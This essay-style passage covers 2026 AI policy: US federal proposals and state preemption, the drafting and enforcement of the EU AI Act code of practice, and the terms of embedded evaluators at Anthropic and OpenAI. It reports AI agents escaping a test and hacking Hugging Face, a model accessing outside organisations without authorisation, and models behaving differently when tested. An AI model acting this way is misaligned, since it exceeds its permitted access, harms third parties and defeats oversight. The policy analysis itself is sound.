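On November 19 Jacobs, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released their outline of the SAFE AI Act. It combines safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties with emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. Maloy emphasised that it would bring in outsiders to check companies' work and leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Her support shows that a federal minimum standard that states can exceed can appeal to Republicans who value state powers. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording and had not introduced a bill.

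| Proposal, 2026 | Federal power over a dangerous model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Audits and fines, with no clear duty to fix what auditors find | Three-year bar on laws "specifically regulating" development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Emergency orders from the Commerce Department | Bar on new obligations about frontier catastrophic risk |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Power to block a release, with appeal to a court | Overrides state AI laws |
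| Anthropic's draft, October | Block only after persuading a court | Overrides laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Emergency authority for serious and immediate danger | States may go further |

Trahan moved in the same direction that month, revising her own proposal so it would preserve stronger state laws. She had conceded that point in June to get Obernolte's support. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had now found a Republican partner without making that concession, and the elections had weakened the case for it.

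Control in Congress changes hands in January 2027, which will give Democrats more say over what reaches a vote. If Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act by then, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will find it easier to block a federal limit on how strict state rules can be than to enact a federal minimum standard, because a federal safety law still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. If neither side can pass its version, the state laws stay in force, which is more acceptable to advocates than to the companies that wanted a single national rule.

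## How companies and advocates help write detailed rules in the EU

American companies have been asking Congress for a single set of rules, which the European Union already has. The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states, but it states many duties broadly. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them with tools "reflecting the state of the art" and to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify which tests to run or how many days developers have to report.

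The EU fills in the details of its laws through co-regulation. Legislators set binding duties, and the people affected then help write a more detailed text on how to meet them. That text may be a code of practice, which companies can choose to follow, or a technical standard, which an official standards body adopts. A company can meet its duties in another way, but it has to convince the regulator that its way is good enough.

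Regulators get expertise they lack and a text they can update faster than a law. They also risk adopting rules that the industry wrote for itself, which is why the capture studies described earlier examined the AI Act. Companies can influence the wording and learn what the regulator will accept, though the final text may require more of them than the law does. Advocacy groups see drafts while there is still time to object, which gives them a role close to the one they would have under tripartism, but without the right to sue. They may also spend months on a text that doesn't reflect their views, and officials can then cite their participation as a sign of broad support.

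### Why the EU used a code for the largest models

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the choice of a code to a lack of time. Legislators added general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks, late in the negotiations and left the provisions on them vague. The EU usually relies on standards bodies to work out the details, but they would have taken too long, so the Act provided for a code to serve until standards exist.

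If the code was not ready by August 2, 2025, or proved inadequate, the Commission could impose "common rules" itself, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* explains. A company that blocked the code would have risked rules over which it had less influence. But companies could also threaten not to sign, and a voluntary code is useless if nobody signs it. Several large developers had said they would not sign the second draft.

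### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on severe risks. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The groups began work in October 2024 with nearly 430 submissions from a public consultation.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on November 14, and participants had two weeks to comment. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on December 19, with comments due by January 15. In it, the chairs acknowledged that they had little time to work through the earlier comments and warned that a suggestion they had accepted might still disappear. The third draft came out on March 11, 2025, and participants had 19 days to respond. By then around 1,000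 stakeholders were involved, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final text appeared on July 10, about ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties took effect.

Short deadlines favour large organisations. A company with a legal department in Brussels can comment on a long technical draft in two weeks, while an advocacy group may have only one person covering all of AI policy.

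CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* estimates that industry made up about 20 percent of participants. Civil society groups pushed for stricter and more detailed obligations, which companies said were unworkable or went beyond the Act. If every participant had counted equally, the advocates should have won most of these arguments.

### What changed between the drafts

| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
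|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent expert testing | Required, with exceptions | Required, with two exceptions |
| Risks every developer must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Four, with discrimination optional | The same four, plus a duty to consider other types of risk |
| What developers must report | Serious incidents and near misses | Serious incidents and near misses | Serious incidents |

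*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, takes the developers' side. It argues that outside evaluation should be optional because the Act lets developers choose internal or external testing, the science of evaluation is young, and few outsiders are qualified to do it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, by contrast welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment, though it thought the third draft had "considerably diluted" the first.

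The developers lost this argument, and the final code requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test a model in addition to the company's own staff, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A developer may skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception addresses the shortage of evaluators without exempting every company. The first could prove generous, since the developer makes the comparison itself and the regulator sees the reasoning afterwards.

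The list of risks caused the most bitter dispute. The first draft's six risks were cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* reported that the third draft made discrimination optional, along with privacy and child sexual abuse material. The Center for Democracy and Technology's (CDT) *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the Act's own definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights. CDT and other groups also wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Their letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), said the code was in danger of "underserving" the Act.

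It is legally unclear whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the Act, which defines such risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, discrimination does not qualify, because a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one can. CDT thought this reading too narrow, because the Act also lists discrimination among its examples of systemic risk.

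The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is a compromise. Developers must always assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks their model might pose, analyse them and decide which are systemic. A company can no longer ignore discrimination, but it can conclude after considering it that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. Lobbyists had asked in their paper for manipulation to come off the compulsory list because it depends on how a company deploys a model, but it stayed on the list.

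Developers got most of what they wanted on near misses, such as when an agent breaks out of a test environment but engineers stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers. The first draft would have required developers to set up a process for reporting such events to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The lobby paper called the scope of this duty unclear and asked for reports on confirmed incidents only. The reporting commitment in the final code covers serious incidents. A near miss is mainly a reason for the developer to reassess its own safety framework, and only if it suggests that the risks are unacceptable. The code also gained firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a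 serious cybersecurity breach.

Developers therefore won on one of these three points and lost on two. The win is weak evidence of lobbying power, because the Act mentions only serious incidents and the chairs may have accepted a good legal argument. Companies did better with their request for a shorter and simpler code. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version.

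The chairs had also planned to include performance indicators to show what counts as keeping each commitment. They left these out of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told participants not to expect any later. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. This change helps the AI Office, which receives the reports, more than it helps outsiders, who see only summaries.

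### Separate meetings for developers

Besides the working groups that everyone could join, developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The first draft drew on one of these workshops. When the third draft came out, the Commission promised developers and member states further workshops, while the chairs planned to invite civil society and smaller companies to additional ones. That spring, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that the largest companies had privileged access. *Regulating AI Agents* also cites an article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati whose title accuses American firms of weakening the code.

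The drafters have reasonable grounds for meeting developers separately, since developers know which tests are feasible and won't discuss security weaknesses or trade secrets in front of a thousand people. The Commission said the planned workshops for civil society would allow "even more targeted interactions". But whoever meets the drafters first can influence what everyone else then comments on.

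The developers' greatest advantage was probably not meetings but the code's dependence on their signatures and no one else's. Google or OpenAI could have made the code irrelevant by refusing to sign, whereas an advocacy group that disliked the final text could only criticise it. This may explain why the developers were not outweighed by the other participants, although they made up only a fifth of the total.

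The chairs of the safety chapter defended the result in a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group on AI risk, republished. They described difficult trade-offs and the limits that the Act placed on them. This partly answers both sides, because a code can't create duties that the law doesn't support, as companies kept pointing out, and the chairs couldn't extend the law when advocates found it too narrow.

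### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed even though it was worried about copyright and trade secrets and said that the code and the AI Act could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, much the same complaint as in the lobby paper. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported that part but called the copyright provisions an overreach and considered other requirements harmful to innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

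xAI accepted outside evaluation and incident reporting but rejected rules on copyright, so safety was evidently not its main obstacle. Copyright rules can cost a developer money on every model it trains. Leading developers had already promised, in some form, most of what the safety chapter requires, either at Seoul or in their own frameworks.

### What a signature changes

The Act binds Meta and Google equally, but they show compliance in different ways. A signatory can point to the code, and the AI Office checks whether it has kept its commitments. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories also benefit from "increased trust". A company that hasn't signed must explain its own methods and persuade the AI Office that they are adequate. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright.

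The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and a regulator can still find that a signatory broke the Act. But when the Commission sets a fine, it must take a company's commitments under the code into account. Signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. Much of the bargaining over vague phrases such as "adequately qualified" will presumably continue there.

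The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, recalls a "very cooperative" approach during that year (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

### The first months of enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

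The AI Office has a small staff for its powers. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for whistleblowers, members of the public with complaints, and companies that build products on others' models.

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face that summer raised the question of whether the new system worked. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to 高's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

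On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was asking some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The question about evaluators concerns the provision that the lobby paper had wanted to make optional. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some developers received no safety questions because they had been in close contact with the Commission for months, one practical benefit of cooperating early.

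A company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it still doesn't reply. On September 11 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly over specific incidents.

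In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests about the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its main duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI's agent escaped from an internal test. But Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from a model's development, and the code asks signatories to track serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the time before release. A signatory would find it awkward to argue that an escape during testing is outside the AI Office's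 authority. Meta, which did not sign the code, could make that argument more easily. If the Commission relies on the code's wording in a dispute, signing will have put companies at a disadvantage they may not have expected.

In these exchanges the regulator asks questions and makes threats, but they don't yet show whether it would recall a popular model or impose a heavy fine.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

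The EU relied on technical standards instead of a code for high-risk systems, the other main group in the AI Act. High-risk systems make or support important decisions, for example in recruitment or credit scoring, or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices and vehicles. A small company that screens job applications has to meet duties on risk management and data quality, and a standard would explain how to meet them.

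The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such a standard. Experts from national delegations draft it and have to reach broad agreement. Once the Commission has accepted the result and published a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, which is better protection than the code offers. Others besides companies can take part, but years of committee meetings favour large firms, much as the code's short deadlines did.

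The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled one out, but in November the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. More than 120 civil society groups and unions opposed the wider package, which they saw as a retreat on fundamental rights.

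The delay had practical causes as well as benefits for industry. CMS, a law firm, says the EU extended the timetable because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact for enforcement. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before receiving the promised standards and guidance, and in many countries it was unclear who would check compliance. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that the EU wanted companies to have the standards before the duties begin.

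But the EU had other ways to respond to late standards besides delaying the law. It could have published its own specifications, or applied the rules on time and enforced them leniently in the first year, as it did with general-purpose models. People whom a recruitment system rejects unfairly are affected in the same way whether the standard or the law is late.

The Commission first proposed that the duties begin a set time after the standards were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. This would have given anyone who wanted a longer delay a reason to work slowly in the standards committees. Legislators instead set fixed dates, which apply even if the standards are late, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for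 stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The first date is the latest the Commission had proposed, so companies get the full delay even if the standards are finished early.

The Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Although it weakened some rules, it also banned "nudification" apps and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. It kept August 2 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, although the companies had asked for a pause there too in their July 2025 letter.

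Much of the difference is probably explained by which detailed text was ready. The code was finished in 2025, and Mistral, which had signed the letter asking for a pause, signed the code as well. After that, it was hard for developers to claim that they didn't know what the law required, though companies with high-risk systems could still say so truthfully. There are other possible explanations. High-risk duties affect many ordinary businesses in every member state, while the duties on the most capable models affect a few firms, most of them American. By the summer of 2026, hacking incidents had also made leniency towards those firms look unwise.

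The arrangement gives those who write a standard some power over when the law takes effect, even without a formal trigger. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, companies can again make the argument for delay that worked in 2026.

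## Who is allowed to examine the most capable models

In August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent developers a set of questions, including how much access they give outside evaluators. A developer has a model's training records, the results of every test it ran and versions that nobody outside the company has used. Regulators and critics mostly see what the developer shows them. A company that ran twenty tests and published only the five that went well would mislead readers about its model without publishing anything false.

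### When a company's silence is informative

Outsiders can sometimes learn from what a company leaves out. In an invented example, each developer knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Publishing is free, anyone can check a published score, and every developer wants outsiders to think well of its model. If nobody published, outsiders would assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only developers with scores near 0 have a reason to stay silent, so outsiders can treat silence as an admission of such a score.

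Now suppose that publishing makes a developer lose the equivalent of 20 points, perhaps because competitors can learn something about its training from the result. Unravelling then stops at 40. Developers below 40 stay silent, and outsiders assume they score 20, the average of that group. A developer with exactly 40 would gain nothing by publishing, since 40 minus the 20-point loss is also 20. A silent developer could now have scored 39 or 2. If the loss rises to 50 points, nobody publishes and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

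The inference also fails when outsiders can't check the score. A developer that scored 10 could announce 90, so people would soon stop believing any announcement of 90.

Evidence about the safety of frontier models often contains trade secrets, and few outsiders could repeat the tests. An evaluator that sees the evidence in confidence can help with both problems by checking the company's claim and publishing a conclusion without the secrets. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, so it matters who chose it, what it saw and what it was free to publish.

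### The forms of access

| Form | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner sees | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own tests | Company | Everything | Company |
| US and UK government institutes | Both sides, by agreement | Models the company hands over | Depends on the agreement |
| Outside evaluator invited for one review | Company | Models or documents for that review | Evaluator, sometimes subject to a company veto |
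| Embedded evaluator | Company | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | Evaluator, after redactions |
| Audit under Illinois law, from 2028 | Company, within independence rules | Evidence of whether it followed its framework | Company, as a summary and a redacted copy |

Only the company, not any of these examiners, can delay a release, and even the stricter Massachusetts proposal would not change that. The EU's AI Office has more power, since it can itself evaluate a model and restrict the model's access to the market.

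OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions and final candidates of its model o3. It named three private evaluators and two government institutes, CAISI, which is the US Commerce Department's testing body, and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". A company that decides which findings are relevant can disclose selectively.

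CAISI cannot require a company to hand over a model. In early 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, an essay on Substack, noted that the announcement had since disappeared from CAISI's website, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agreements still held. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year, more than five times its budget, to carry out its tasks under President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

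### American reviews before release in 2026

In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to the signing of an executive order on reviewing frontier models. The order would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a model before release, but only if the developer agreed. The night before the ceremony, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI each spoke with Trump, and David Sacks told officials that the order was unnecessary. The White House cancelled the ceremony the next morning.

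Trump said he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The Substack essay treats the episode as proof that any powerful company could veto even a voluntary review. The timing supports that reading, but Trump had long opposed AI regulation and may not have needed much persuading. OpenAI had supported the order, so the industry was not united against it.

On June 2 Trump signed a different order, on cybersecurity, which created a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. Officials and companies had until August 1 to work out the details, and they had not finished when Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the order. Amazon researchers then reported a way around one of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12 the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive, which covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted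 version. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down worldwide, because it could not tell which users were foreign.

*Algorithmic Prior Restraint* criticises the government for using export controls when it had just created a voluntary route for such cases. This is a little unfair, because the route still lacked procedures and Fable 5 was already on sale. But the two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, and a source told Axios that having one might have made the export controls unnecessary.

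Anthropic and the government negotiated in private until June 30 and left no public record of what either side had demanded or agreed to. OpenAI then held its own talks with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive". The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

Both orders made review voluntary, and no law obliged OpenAI to negotiate. The export-control directive was the only binding step. But after June 12 every developer knew that the Commerce Department could remove a product from the market within days, so declining to talk became risky. Bullock called the directive an improvised licensing scheme. That description fits the talks too, since a proper licensing agency has written criteria and must give reasons. The talks may have made the models safer, but outsiders can't judge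 because they learned only that the companies released the models.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord and the two executives' promises were voluntary.

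Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. Anthropic gave the six evaluators company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its risk teams have, and encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

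These terms were a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published five days later, but METR had agreed to it earlier, on terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage. Although Anthropic did neither, readers had only METR's word that the company's comments had not changed the conclusions.

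### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research is studying whether models might covertly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will monitor and help debug training.

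Apollo and Transluce published their terms in some detail, so one can compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
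| What the company may redact | Categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI had to approve each member of the team and decides on every request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

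The most restrictive clause forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one of these. If that model behaves worse than the released ones, the public won't find out, though OpenAI's board committee will.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that its agreement bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers could reasonably take a refusal as a bad sign, since OpenAI should be able to confirm a true and harmless statement easily, unless it also contained a trade secret.

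Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing". Evaluators restricted to approved employees are less likely to hear from someone who is worried.

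OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce's own description of its access strongly supports that conclusion.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company had listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for outside assessment. A delay makes sense for a weakness that criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for warning developers first about such security flaws, but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.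 Publishing evidence that a model deceives its users doesn't help anyone cause harm, so a delay mainly spares the company embarrassment.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Apollo argued for embedded access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face began at a much earlier stage of development. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company months before customers see it. Whether it succeeds also depends on the company's monitoring, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real work.

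The argument is convincing, and it makes the ban on publishing results about internal-only models look worse, since Apollo is most concerned about those models.

Companies have good reasons to limit access, however. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Every evaluator who holds such information is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a point it had exposed by mistake. METR believed that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both attacks near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

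Security explains why evaluators work on company laptops in company offices. It is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's limits on which employees evaluators may talk to, because evaluators trusted with unreleased models could presumably also keep conversations confidential.

### Can an evaluator be independent of its host?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw.

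METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn investigation but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. Refusing fees addresses the most direct form of dependence, but not friendships between evaluators and developers' staff or the fear of losing access, which may matter more to a small organisation whose reputation depends on seeing what others can't.

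In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits if they trust the models it evaluates. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

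In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can apply shared accounting rules, but AI evaluators have to use judgement, and other researchers can't find their mistakes if the evidence stays secret. On this view, even a perfectly independent evaluator is a poor substitute for publication. That is probably right while the science is so young, but companies won't publish everything, and an evaluator's informed opinion with a list of what is missing is better than the company's opinion alone.

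### What the evaluators found

In its first major investigation inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR tried to determine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who conducted some 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. On a combined benchmark score, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent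 of the current acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already published a figure of about 1.7. METR added data on newer internal models, a view on the cause, and the credibility of an organisation outside Anthropic. Some of METR's team had expected much less acceleration, which makes the result more believable.

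Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. For this investigation, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The report therefore doesn't show how the new terms will work.

The public can't safely conclude, as Mowshowitz did, that the hidden evidence made an even stronger case for acceleration. Anthropic said that publishing it would have had serious downsides, and a company in that position stays silent about good and bad results alike, as in the invented example. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

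METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. It also said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra went further and wrote that a threshold in Anthropic's policy for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been passed. METR was thus willing to embarrass its host on a sensitive subject, which counts against the strongest version of Gyges's charge.

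Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the updated one. Even if METR's questions prompted that revision, it would describe the risk better without making the model safer.

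METR also ran a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. The pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, was a rare case of several competitors submitting to the same examination. A shared format makes a company's refusal easier to notice because readers can see what its rivals agreed to show.

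The November findings had more effect outside Anthropic. According to NPR, Alex Bores and Nathan Calvin were among those who responded by calling for new rules on AI systems that build better AI. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should see the full report. A subpoena would not require Anthropic's consent, and members of Congress could in principle read the redacted evidence without showing it to the company's competitors.

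## How harm after release leads to lawsuits, investigations and new limits

A subpoena can force a company to hand over evidence that it would not show an evaluator, but courts and agencies seldom issue one until a product has hurt someone. A victim's family or a journalist usually documents the harm first. Lawyers then look for an existing law that fits it, such as the rule that manufacturers must warn customers of dangers they know about. Advocates cite the lawsuit when they ask for new laws, and officials open investigations. The company often changes its product or pays the family before a court rules.

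These steps put different kinds of pressure on a company. Damages compensate for a past injury and don't oblige the company to change anything, though a company that expects more such cases may find it cheaper to fix the product. An injunction is a court order that requires the company to do something or to stop doing it. Litigation also makes each side hand over relevant documents, which may reveal what the company knew and help the next person who sues. A regulator can influence a company just by threatening to act, as long as the company can't be sure the threat is empty.

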